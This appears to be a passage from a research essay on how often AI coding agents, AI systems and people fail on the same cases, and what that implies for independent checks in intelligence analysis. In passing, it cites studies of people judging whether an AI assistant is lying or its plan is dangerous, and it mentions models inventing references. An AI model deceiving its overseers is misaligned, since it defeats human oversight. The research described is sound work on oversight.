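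Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Twelve of the others did not produce the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. The researchers then ran the 48 versions on the same million cases and compared all 241 output values with those of a reference program.

Twenty-seven versions never failed. The whole set had 429 coincident failures, whereas independent versions with the same failure rates would have had about 115. The z statistic was 29.2, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the observed number was only 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, so the agents' failures seem less closely related than the students'.

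### One poor version and one shared mistake

A single bad version makes that comparison misleading. It failed on 10,469 cases, while the other 47 versions had about 8,128 failures between them, as calculated from their average failure counts. If all the versions failed independently, the bad one would fail together with at least one other on about 85 cases (10,469 × 8,128 / 1,000,000), which is nearly three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences.

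Without the bad version, the expected number of coincident failures falls to about 31, but the observed number hardly changes. When the researchers analysed the Python, Rust and Pascal versions separately, each group had 419 coincident failures. The bad version can belong to only one of those groups, so at least 419 coincident failures would remain without it, more than 13 times the expected number. The students' programs, without their worst version, had more than 18 times the expected number.

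Even this understates the clustering, because a case counts once whether two versions fail on it or twenty. Ron and colleagues published enough figures to work out how many versions failed together. Twenty-one versions failed at least once, and in 121 pairs of them, both versions failed on exactly the same cases. This is possible only if 16 versions had identical failures and two of the others matched each other.

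The voting results show that two more versions, including the bad one, failed on all of the group's 419 cases as well as on others. If 18 versions fail on those cases, voting fails in the 5,406 possible sets of three that contain at least two of them. The separate pair makes another 46 sets fail. The total is 5,452, exactly the number of sets that the researchers found to fail at least once.

Eighteen of the 48 agent-written versions failed on the same 419 cases, whereas no more than eight of the 27 student versions failed on any one case. The average pair of agent-written versions failed together on about 57 cases in a million, roughly 550 times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. For the student versions, that ratio was about 36.

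The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Conditions 9 and 14 of the program's 15 test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees, or lie on a line.

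The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 encloses them, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, a program with this fault uses the larger circle and wrongly reports that the points do not fit. Such cases are rare in random data, and a version that fails on 419 cases in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing a 200-case acceptance test.

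Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That does not explain the circle mistake very well, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer. The mistake seems more likely to come from a part of the problem that is hard for many agents. But difficulty may not fully explain it either, because none of the Rust programs failed on condition 2, which asks the same question about consecutive points. Conditions 9 and 14 ask it about points spaced further apart in the list.

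### Different vendors, different languages

The researchers deliberately varied the harness, model and language, a form of forced diversity, but this made little difference to the versions that failed. The table covers the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once.

| Pairs of versions | Number of pairs | Pairs that failed on exactly the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same harness | 52 | 34 (65%) |
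| Different harnesses | 158 | 87 (55%) |
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

Vendor choice did affect whether a version failed at all. None of the eleven admitted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed. Someone who knew this beforehand would have done better to use one Codex program than to combine programs from several vendors.

Voting still reduced failures about threefold, from 387 cases for the average version to 131 for the average set of three, compared with a 19-fold reduction in 1986. Most of the gain came from outvoting the one bad version. Without it, voting reduces the average only from 173 failures to 123. About 31 per cent of the sets of three contained at least two of the 18 versions that failed together, and these sets got all 419 cases wrong. With five versions voting, those 18 would still form a majority in 27 per cent of sets.

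Ron and colleagues present their results as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results support using a vote to protect against an unusually bad program, but give much less support for using one to protect against a mistake that more than a third of the agents make.

### How much of the possible gain does voting achieve?

The launch program is only one problem, and might be an unusual one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt, making five attempts at each combination. The researchers kept the programs that passed three basic tests, then ran each on about 30 more, many of them edge cases such as the largest input allowed.

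They measured how much of the gain that independent failures would have allowed was actually achieved by voting:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of a majority vote among them, and R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the programs failed independently. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting achieved the whole gain expected from independent failures, and 0 means that it achieved none of it.

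Five-program votes raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44. Independent failures would therefore have raised it to about 0.95.

| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
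| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking one model several times achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Using different models helped most, and rewording the prompt hardly helped. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an effectiveness of 0.69 with five programs, so the choice of models can matter. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98. The most reliable pair reached 0.97.

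On ordinary tests, 66 per cent of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and this rose to 72 per cent on difficult edge cases.

The researchers also read through about 650 faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Three AI-written assessments could likewise reach different conclusions from the same bad assumption, and an official who saw them disagree might wrongly infer that the assessments were independent.

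Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and some of the models they did test were old by 2026. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so newer systems might do better. But programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### Shared wrong answers outside programming

Intelligence questions are more like exam questions than programming tasks, because the system has to give an answer instead of writing code. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models from different leading companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict which models would share wrong answers.

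The researchers gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 responses to each, and used file compression to measure how similar the models' writing was. Compression saves space on repeated patterns, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. The researchers adjusted for how often each character occurred, to focus on the order of the characters. They then gave the models ten sets of questions with known answers and counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer.

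Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. The average score for agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Even the least similar pairs therefore shared more errors than chance predicts. The correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. This is too weak for an agency to use in choosing which two systems to buy, and the researchers have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models improves a group's answers.

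Similarity in meaning did not by itself predict the score, which was 0.141 for the pairs whose responses were most alike in meaning and 0.139 for the least alike. Two systems can write reports that say quite different things and still be prone to the same errors.

Measuring the models in pairs can also understate the chance of the worst outcome, in which every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading language models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11 per cent. On a harder set, the language models were all wrong on 6 of 200 questions, or 3 per cent, while the statistical model predicted 0.5 per cent.

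By the paper's own account, this calculation overstates the gap. The counts are so small that a few mistakes in the answer keys would matter. But the gap remained when the pool contained only one model from each company. The launch programs had the same pattern, with a few cases that each caused many versions to fail.

### Several AI systems, one channel

Suppose an agency asks three AI systems from different companies whether a neighbouring country's troop movements are an exercise, and all three say yes. It would be a mistake to treat their answers as independent. In the launch experiment, on the 419 cases that caused most of the trouble, when one version failed there was a 36 per cent chance that another version, picked at random, had failed too.

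Unless the agency has measured how often the systems fail together on similar questions, it would be safer to treat them as parts of one AI-assisted channel. The extra systems can still improve that channel, but they cannot replace a channel that fails on different cases. These experiments also provide some evidence, though only for programs, about whether people working without AI would provide such a channel.

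### Did people and agents stumble on the same parts?

Both sets of launch programs contained geometry faults. The table compares the faults that Ron and colleagues found with the four that Knight and Leveson described in detail.

| Part of the problem | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing angles (conditions 3 and 10) | Four programmers compared cosines instead of angles | Some Gemini versions compared the angle on the other side of the corner |
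| Three points on a line | More than one programmer forgot one of the possible arrangements | Not reported |
| Fitting three points in a circle (conditions 2, 9 and 14) | Not among the four faults | The dominant fault in 9 and 14; a wrong formula in 2 |
| Distance from a line (condition 7) | Not among the four faults | A version measured the distance to a segment of the line |
| Slips and omissions | A function with no return value; a wrong index | Missing checks on whether conditions 8, 12 and 13 applied |

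The students' and agents' faults were most alike in comparing angles. The two groups replaced the required comparison with different ones that are equivalent to it in exact arithmetic, and both went wrong because the comparison function rounds to six digits. This fits the finding by Brilliant and colleagues that some inputs cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. But these faults caused few coincident failures in either experiment. They caused eight among the students, and only about ten of the agents' 419 shared cases could have come from them.

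The published figures do not allow a full comparison. Knight and Leveson counted each faulty piece of code, whereas Ron and colleagues counted the versions that failed on each condition. The table also omits 41 of the students' 45 faults, and some of those may have involved circles.

The test cases also differed. Knight reports that the points in the original experiment had coordinates between −40 and 40, rounded to the nearest tenth, and that some values were more likely than others. In the 2026 experiment, according to Shape of Code, every value between −100 and 100 was equally likely. The blog's author expected a different distribution to expose a different number of faults, and changed the test generator to try one. The two sets of tests could have produced very different failure counts even if students and agents had made identical mistakes.

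### Pairing human programs with AI programs

A better comparison runs human and AI programs on the same cases, as Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) did for three competition problems in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. The human programs came from an online archive and were several years old, so they were written without language models. That makes them the closest thing in these experiments to a human-only channel. Fourteen models wrote the AI programs in four programming languages.

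The researchers counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed, and measured how much less often pairs failed than single programs did. To compare programs of similar quality, they removed the least reliable ones until the average failure rates matched.

| Problem and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 times fewer failures | 3,345 times fewer | 6,342 times fewer |
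| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 times fewer | 119 times fewer | 407 times fewer |

Mixed pairs did best on both problems. Some failed together less often than independent programs would, a negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible.

The very large numbers warrant caution because, at these low failure rates, nearly all the remaining programs are perfect and a handful of faulty ones determines the result. Without the filtering, mixed pairs failed only about 2, 8 and 15 times less often on the three problems. The filtering may also explain why Almeida and colleagues found very large gains from pairing AI programs in different languages, while the other two studies found small ones.

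The reasons for the difference between people and AI matter more than its size. The 3n+1 task is to examine every number between two given numbers. About 43 per cent of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 cases out of 5,000, while programs from commercial models failed on only about 2.5 per cent. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 cases, so these programmers had probably assumed that the smaller one would always come first. The smaller, freely available models had trouble with the same cases as the people.

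The commercial models may have avoided this trap because they were trained on text about it. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that solutions and discussions of such problems have been online for years. On the third problem, Factors and Factorials, the AI programs failed on nearly every case, while people found most cases only moderately difficult. The researchers suspect that the models got the output format wrong. People and AI systems found different cases hard partly because of a well-known trick and a formatting rule, and neither gives much reason to expect the same difference in a crisis that nobody has written about.

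## Do people and AI systems go wrong on the same cases?

The idea of treating a person and a machine as two channels is more than twenty years old. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied the software models to radiologists who use a detection program to look for breast cancer in mammograms. Strigini had earlier worked with Littlewood and Popov on the theory of software diversity.

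The program scans a mammogram and puts marks, called prompts, on areas that might show cancer. A radiologist or other trained reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The designers meant the prompts to draw attention to features a reader might overlook, not to diagnose cancer. Both the reader and the program can raise false alarms, but the paper's calculations cover only missed cancers.

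### Two models of a reader and a program

In the procedure that best fits the designers' intention, the reader first examines the images alone. He or she then looks at the prompts and checks every marked area as carefully as the features already noticed. Strigini and colleagues describe this with a "parallel" model. The reader has to detect a suspicious feature and then classify it as probable cancer or not. Detection fails only if the program and the reader both miss the feature:

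P(both miss) = P(program misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

This is Littlewood and Miller's formula with a person as one of the channels, so if the program tends to overlook the same cancers as readers, it is less useful than its own miss rate suggests. The program cannot help with classification. If a reader notices a tumour and judges it harmless, the patient goes home even if the program marked it.

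Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would behave as this model assumes. Readers may not separate detection from classification, and they may judge a feature differently if the program has marked it. The model also assumes that the program's output does not change how well the reader examines the rest of the image.

Their second, "sequential" model drops these assumptions. The program goes first, and the reader looks at the images and the prompts together. The reader has one probability of failure when the program has succeeded and another when it has failed:

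P(reader fails) = P(program succeeds) × P(reader fails | program succeeds) + P(program fails) × P(reader fails | program fails)

Strigini and colleagues apply this formula separately to each class of cancers and then average the results. They made up the numbers in the following example but considered them realistic in size.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
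| Program fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the program has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the program has not | 18% | 90% |

The reader's overall miss rate is then 18.9 per cent:

Easy: 0.93 × 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.18 = 0.143

Difficult: 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.90 = 0.605

All: 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189

In the example, making the program ten times less likely to fail on easy cancers, which are nine-tenths of the total, would lower the reader's miss rate only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1 per cent, because a reader is 50 percentage points more likely to miss a difficult cancer when the program has failed on it, but only 4 points more likely to miss an easy one. Even a perfect program would leave the miss rate at 16.6 per cent, because readers also miss cancers that the program has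 marked.

The 50-point gap has two possible causes. The lack of a prompt may mislead the reader, or the cancers in the difficult class may vary widely in difficulty, so that the program and the reader both fail on the hardest ones without influencing each other. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how readers do on the same cancers without seeing the program's output.

### Cancers the program failed to mark

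Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) made this comparison without planning to, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They started from a British trial of a commercial detection program, in which 50 readers each read 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without. On average, the prompts made no significant difference. The program missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it fails.

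The researchers therefore put together 60 new cases, half of them with cancer. The program had marked the right place on 10 of the 30 cancers, only wrong places on 11, and nothing on 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read these cases with the prompts and recalled 52 per cent of the patients with cancer, compared with 76 per cent in the trial. Either the program's failures had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard. To find out which, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same images without prompts.

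| What the program had done | Correct decisions, readers with prompts | Correct decisions, readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places on a cancer case | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing on a cancer case | 21% | 46% |
| Put marks on a healthy case | 92% | 87% |
| Marked nothing on a healthy case | 94% | 88% |

Both explanations were partly right. Readers who never saw the program's prompts missed 10 per cent of the cancers it had marked and 43 per cent of those it had not, so they and the program had trouble with the same cancers even though neither could influence the other. Readers who did see the prompts missed 61 per cent of the unmarked cancers.

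Readers without prompts, in effect a human-only channel, caught 57 per cent of the program's misses, while readers with prompts, an AI-assisted channel, caught 39 per cent.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with prompts also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers and better on healthy patients, which suggests that they were more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance may explain part of the difference, though the prompts may also have caused it. The difference remains large when the six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram are excluded. Readers with prompts then recalled 33 per cent of the patients with unmarked cancers, and readers without prompts recalled 54 per cent.

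The readers with prompts had also learned from the earlier trial that the program seldom missed a cancer, and nobody told them that this set was different. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire about the new set, four thought the program had missed the usual proportion of cancers.

### Gains and losses behind an average

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) went back to the original trial to see whether the average had hidden gains and losses. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the proportion of readers who missed it without prompts, much as Eckhardt and Lee had defined difficulty for programs. They scored each reader's ability as the proportion of cancer patients the reader recalled without prompts minus the proportion of healthy patients recalled.

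With prompts, the 44 less able readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most able readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. The researchers chose how to divide the readers and cancers after seeing where the effects were, and the second group had only six readers, so the true loss could be much smaller (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points). Readers who do unusually well on one reading also tend to do less well on another by chance alone, although the researchers did not think this affected their results much.

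We can roughly estimate the covariance in the parallel model from the same data if we count every missed cancer, not only failures of detection. Without prompts, readers missed about 10 per cent of the easier cancers and 69 per cent of the harder ones. The program missed 18 and 73 per cent. If reader and program failed independently within each group, both would miss about 14 per cent of all the cancers. If they failed independently across the whole set, both would miss about 8 per cent. The difference, about 6 percentage points, is the estimated covariance. The estimate is rough partly because the paper gives the number of correctly marked cancers as 41 in one place and 45 in another.

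### How a machine's output changes a person's answer

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several causes of such errors besides complacency, which people often blame. Some of these can affect a reader who distrusts the program. A reader may stop searching an image sooner if it has no marks. This can be rational, because the program marks most healthy mammograms, so an unmarked one is reassuring. A reader may also notice a borderline feature that they would normally have acted on, but wait for a prompt to confirm it. Checking many false prompts also takes time and attention.

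A further cause is that people sometimes make less effort when they know that others are working on the same task. Alberdi and colleagues think that the mere availability of a computer aid can have this effect, whatever the aid's output. If so, a human-only team might become less careful just because it knew that an AI-assisted team was answering the same question, even if it never saw the other team's answer.

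Language models can influence professionals in a similar way. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which incorrect recommendations from a language model reduced physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. The physicians had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

People's answers can also influence an AI system's. In another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a clinician and a language model both listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3 per cent of the sampled cases when the model answered first, and in 48 per cent when it answered after the clinician. That analysis was done after the trial and covered only 58 cases, but the difference is very large. An AI system that has read the human team's draft may therefore be no more independent than a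 reader who has seen the prompts.

### Reasons to expect shared errors and different ones

Amoei and colleagues apply Knight and Leveson's result, and Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of it, to doctors who use language models. They think it plausible that a doctor and a model will fail on different cases, because the causes of their failures differ so much. Exhausted or burnt-out doctors report more major errors, and doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Language models don't get tired, but they invent references and accept dangerous premises that they should correct. They may also give different answers when someone repeats a question or reorders the facts.

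But language models learn from what people have written and may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead people. One is anchoring, or holding on to a first impression despite later evidence. Researchers have found it in doctors and in language models.

Amoei and colleagues point out that people and AI systems can make an error with the same name on different cases. A doctor may anchor on what the patient says first, and a model on whatever comes first in its prompt. But if two teams of analysts receive the same file with a misleading report at the top, both kinds of anchoring could lead to the same mistake.

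Learning from people can also remove an error, which may be why commercial models mostly avoided the trap in the 3n+1 competition problem. Even if people and models share no weaknesses, some cases may contain too little information for either to get right.

### Three counts of shared errors

To measure the overlap, researchers have to score people and an AI system on the same cases, with neither seeing the other's answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,957 questions from eight collections. Most of the questions resemble the work of supervising AI systems, such as judging whether a claim is true, whether an AI assistant is lying or whether its plan is dangerous. Groups of three people recruited online answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's. The researchers compared these answers with those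 of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, a South Korean study, compares radiologists' original mammogram readings with those of an AI system working alone. It covers 454 women who had already had cancer in one breast and developed it in the other. The mammograms came from routine follow-up, not a screening trial. Because the women also had ultrasound and other examinations, doctors found cancers that both the radiologists and the AI system had missed on the mammogram. In ordinary screening, such cancers may go unnoticed until they cause symptoms.

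The third comparison involves judgements of quality. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of language models trained for the task with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches in management.

| | People online and Sonnet | Radiologists and AI system | Experts and trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,957 questions | 454 cancers | 89 pitches |
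| People wrong | 37.5% | 46.5% | 58.4% |
| AI wrong | 34.7% | 40.3% | 37.1% |
| Both wrong if independent | 13.0% | 18.7% | 21.7% |
| Both wrong in fact | 22.0% | 31.9% | 22.5% |
| People right when the AI was wrong | 37% | 21% | 39% |

The last row matters most for a human-only channel. If the failures were independent, people would be right as often on the AI's errors as on all cases: 62 per cent of the time for the people online, 54 per cent for the radiologists and 42 per cent for the experts. The experts came close to this, but with only 89 pitches, a modest correlation could easily have been missed. The other two groups fell far short, though they were still right on more than a third of the AI's errors in one comparison and about a fifth in the other.

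In the first two comparisons, people and the AI were both wrong on the same case about 1.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The ratio was about 36 for the average pair of student programs in the 1986 experiment, but a ratio that large is possible only when failures are rare. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 per cent of the questions, so even if people had shared all its errors, the ratio would have been only 2.7. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 100 means that people share all of the AI's errors, the people online scored about 40 and the radiologists about 60.

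Several features of the study by Shi and colleagues could have affected its result. The researchers chose collections of questions on which a test model scored below 70 per cent, so the questions are harder for AI than most. The human participants were not experts. For most of the collections, the instructions did not say whether participants could search the web, and nobody knows how many did. Some may have consulted an AI system, which would have made the overlap look larger than it is when people and AI systems work independently.

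Shi and colleagues also calculated the correlation between two sources' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they fall on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. If someone could always pick the right answer whenever at least one source had it, pairing a model with people would give 78 to 79 per cent accuracy, and pairing the two models about 75 per cent. Amoei and colleagues report that Zöller and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave physicians and language models the same 2,133 medical cases. The physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another.

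These results suggest that people make a better second channel than another AI system of similar accuracy, though not an independent one.

### Small tumours and missing evidence

Other mammography studies support both expectations about human and AI errors. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI system failed to locate 13 malignant growths, and the median human error rate on those was 63 per cent. Many of the growths the AI missed were therefore hard for people too, although measuring the overlap would also require the human error rate on the other growths.

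*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The median size was 9 millimetres for the cancers the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those people missed, so the AI's advantage did not come from spotting the smallest tumours. Because the study left out cancers that both had missed, it shows how their errors can differ but not how often they do.

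Some shared errors come mostly from gaps in the evidence, not from how a person or a machine reasons. Radiologists and the AI system both missed 145 of the 454 South Korean cancers. Some of those may not have been visible on any mammogram, in which case no reader of mammograms could have found them, but an ultrasound scan could have. Two teams of analysts who work from the same reports face a similar problem if the reports omit the decisive fact.

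### Forecasts, and the lack of an answer key

Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than reading mammograms or answering test questions, because analysts often have to say what will happen next. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Their errors had a correlation of 0.963, so people and the model seem to have almost always been wrong together.

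A high correlation between the errors of human and AI forecasts is only weak evidence that they go wrong on the same cases. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both forecasters. If an event happens, a person who gave it a 60 per cent chance and a model that gave it 70 per cent both have negative errors, although both expected it. If half of the events happen and two forecasters guess at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86.

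The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514. Answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25, which is better, so the questions or the scoring may be unusual. Measuring how often people and the model were wrong together would require counting the events that happened despite low probabilities in both sets of forecasts, and those that did not happen despite high ones.

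Byun and Wilder also used forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, where the correlation between the errors was only 0.216. Both errors were measured against the same true result for each experiment, so this figure is not a clean measure of overlap either. But it suggests that the overlap depends heavily on the kind of question.

None of these comparisons used intelligence questions, so they cannot show how often a human-only team would catch an AI-assisted team's mistakes in a crisis. Crisis simulations such as the Taiwan Strait wargame can show whether people and AI systems make the same choices, but they have no answer key, so nobody can count the errors that people and AI systems share.

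### A more accurate team can be a worse check

Studies of people working with AI often test whether the combination is more accurate than either alone. That comparison doesn't show whether people and AI make errors on the same cases when working separately. The combination can fail to improve accuracy even when those errors rarely coincide.

Shi and colleagues also tested people who had help from AI. In one arrangement, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and suggested answers to those it was confident about. With this help, people's accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent overall, but it fell from 36 to 22 per cent on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone. The share of all questions that both people and Gemini got wrong rose from 23.4 to 28.6 per cent.

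In another arrangement, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without marking the one it preferred. Accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 per cent, but people corrected only 21 per cent of Sonnet's errors, down from 37. In the collection about lying AI systems, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

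Shi and colleagues recruited people separately for each arrangement and cannot show that they assigned them at random, so they do not claim that the help caused these changes. However, the pattern is the same as in the mammography experiments. An agency that measured only its analysts' accuracy could introduce the first arrangement, record an improvement and not notice that they had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

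Two channels may also make different mistakes without anyone benefiting. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided people would have been right on 78 per cent of the questions, nearly 13 points more than Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules that chose between a person's answer and a model's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. They tested these rules in 260 combinations of questions, models and settings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate source.

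People can also reject a correct AI finding. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two readers examined each case in turn, and the second reader missed 45 cancers. The first reader had also missed 32 of these. In the other 13 cases, the first reader was an AI system that had correctly marked the cancer, and the second reader rejected the mark.

Byun and Wilder worked out how much shared error someone can tolerate if they do not know exactly how good an AI system is. Suppose a forecaster wants a rule for adjusting her own forecasts in the light of the AI's, and wants to be certain that the rule will make her more accurate on average. If her errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, and the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative, she can always find one. If the errors may be positively correlated, a rule of this kind exists only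 when

γ < δ × s

Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest covariance she is willing to assume between the AI's forecasts and the truth. The share of the variation in her forecasts that is error is s. If half of that variation is error, γ can be almost half of δ, but if only a tenth is, γ must be less than a tenth of δ. A good forecaster can therefore be sure of gaining from the AI only if the two share very few errors.

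Byun and Wilder then tried to make GPT-5's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian was the only approach they tested that produced a negative correlation, and it did so only on the social science experiments, where the correlation fell from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, with average squared error rising from 0.029 to 0.035. Yet combining them with the human forecasts gave a slightly lower error than before, 0.0049 instead of 0.0051. The gain is tiny, but it fits the prediction from the software models that a less accurate partner can be more useful if it fails on different cases.

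## How far do results about programs carry over to intelligence analysis?

Analysts' working conditions differ from those of the programmers in the software experiments. Some differences should make two teams of analysts fail together more often than the programs did, and others less often.

### Questions, training and answer keys

A program's specification corresponds to the question that officials put to analysts. Knight and Leveson rewrote their specification after an earlier study had exposed its ambiguities, and they traced none of the shared faults to it. Nobody can test a crisis question this way before asking it, and its wording may suggest an answer. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, or National Intelligence Estimate, titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Its main conclusions were wrong, and a presidential commission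 led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (the WMD Commission) investigated why. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq points out that the title "foretells the conclusion". Two teams given a question worded like that would start from the same assumption, which should raise the correlation between their failures.

Unlike a program, which has to work with whatever input arrives, an analyst can ask for another satellite photograph or reply that the evidence is too weak to support an answer. An agency can also recruit people from different disciplines, while the students who wrote the 1986 programs had all taken similar classes. These options should make analysts' errors less correlated, if analysts and agencies use them.

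The gold program supplied the right answers in the 1986 experiment. Its counterpart here is the truth about the crisis, which may take years to emerge. Until it does, mistakes that two teams share go uncorrected, though the lack of known answers does not cause the teams to fail together. The students could check their programs against 15 worked examples, while analysts often have only each other's opinions to check against.

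When the truth does emerge, it can push analysts toward a new shared error. In November 1990, American agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had been much closer. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to more than 30,000. Learning of these underestimates helped cause analysts to overestimate Iraq's weapons programmes later. The WMD Commission found that they were so determined not to be fooled again that they took missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

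### Evidence that misleads both teams

In the software experiments, the input contained everything needed to work out the answer, so programmers could in principle write a program that got every case right. Even the NASA programs, which had to cope with broken sensors, had enough information because the instrument had spare ones. An intelligence report, however, can be false without containing any clue that it is. Two teams that reason perfectly from the same false report will both reach the wrong conclusion. The experiments never tested this cause of joint failure.

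An example with invented numbers shows how much it could matter. Suppose that the evidence is sound on 95 per cent of questions. On those, each of two teams is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other. On the remaining 5 per cent, both teams receive the same false report, and each has a 90 per cent chance of believing it. Then

P(one team is wrong) = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0925

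P(both teams are wrong) = 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.0429

If the teams failed independently across all questions, both would be wrong on 0.0925², or 0.86 per cent, of them. The actual figure is five times as high, and false reports account for about 94 per cent of the joint failures. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model again, except that the hard cases are hard because the evidence is false.

Now suppose the teams use such different methods that they never make a mistake on the same question when the evidence is sound. They are still both wrong on 4.05 per cent of questions, hardly fewer than before. If they instead had separate sources, and false reports reached each team independently, both would be wrong on only 0.86 per cent, though neither team would be more accurate.

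Working without AI is a difference in method. In this example, it would greatly reduce joint failures only if it made one team less likely to believe the reports that fool the other.

### An opponent who chooses the cases

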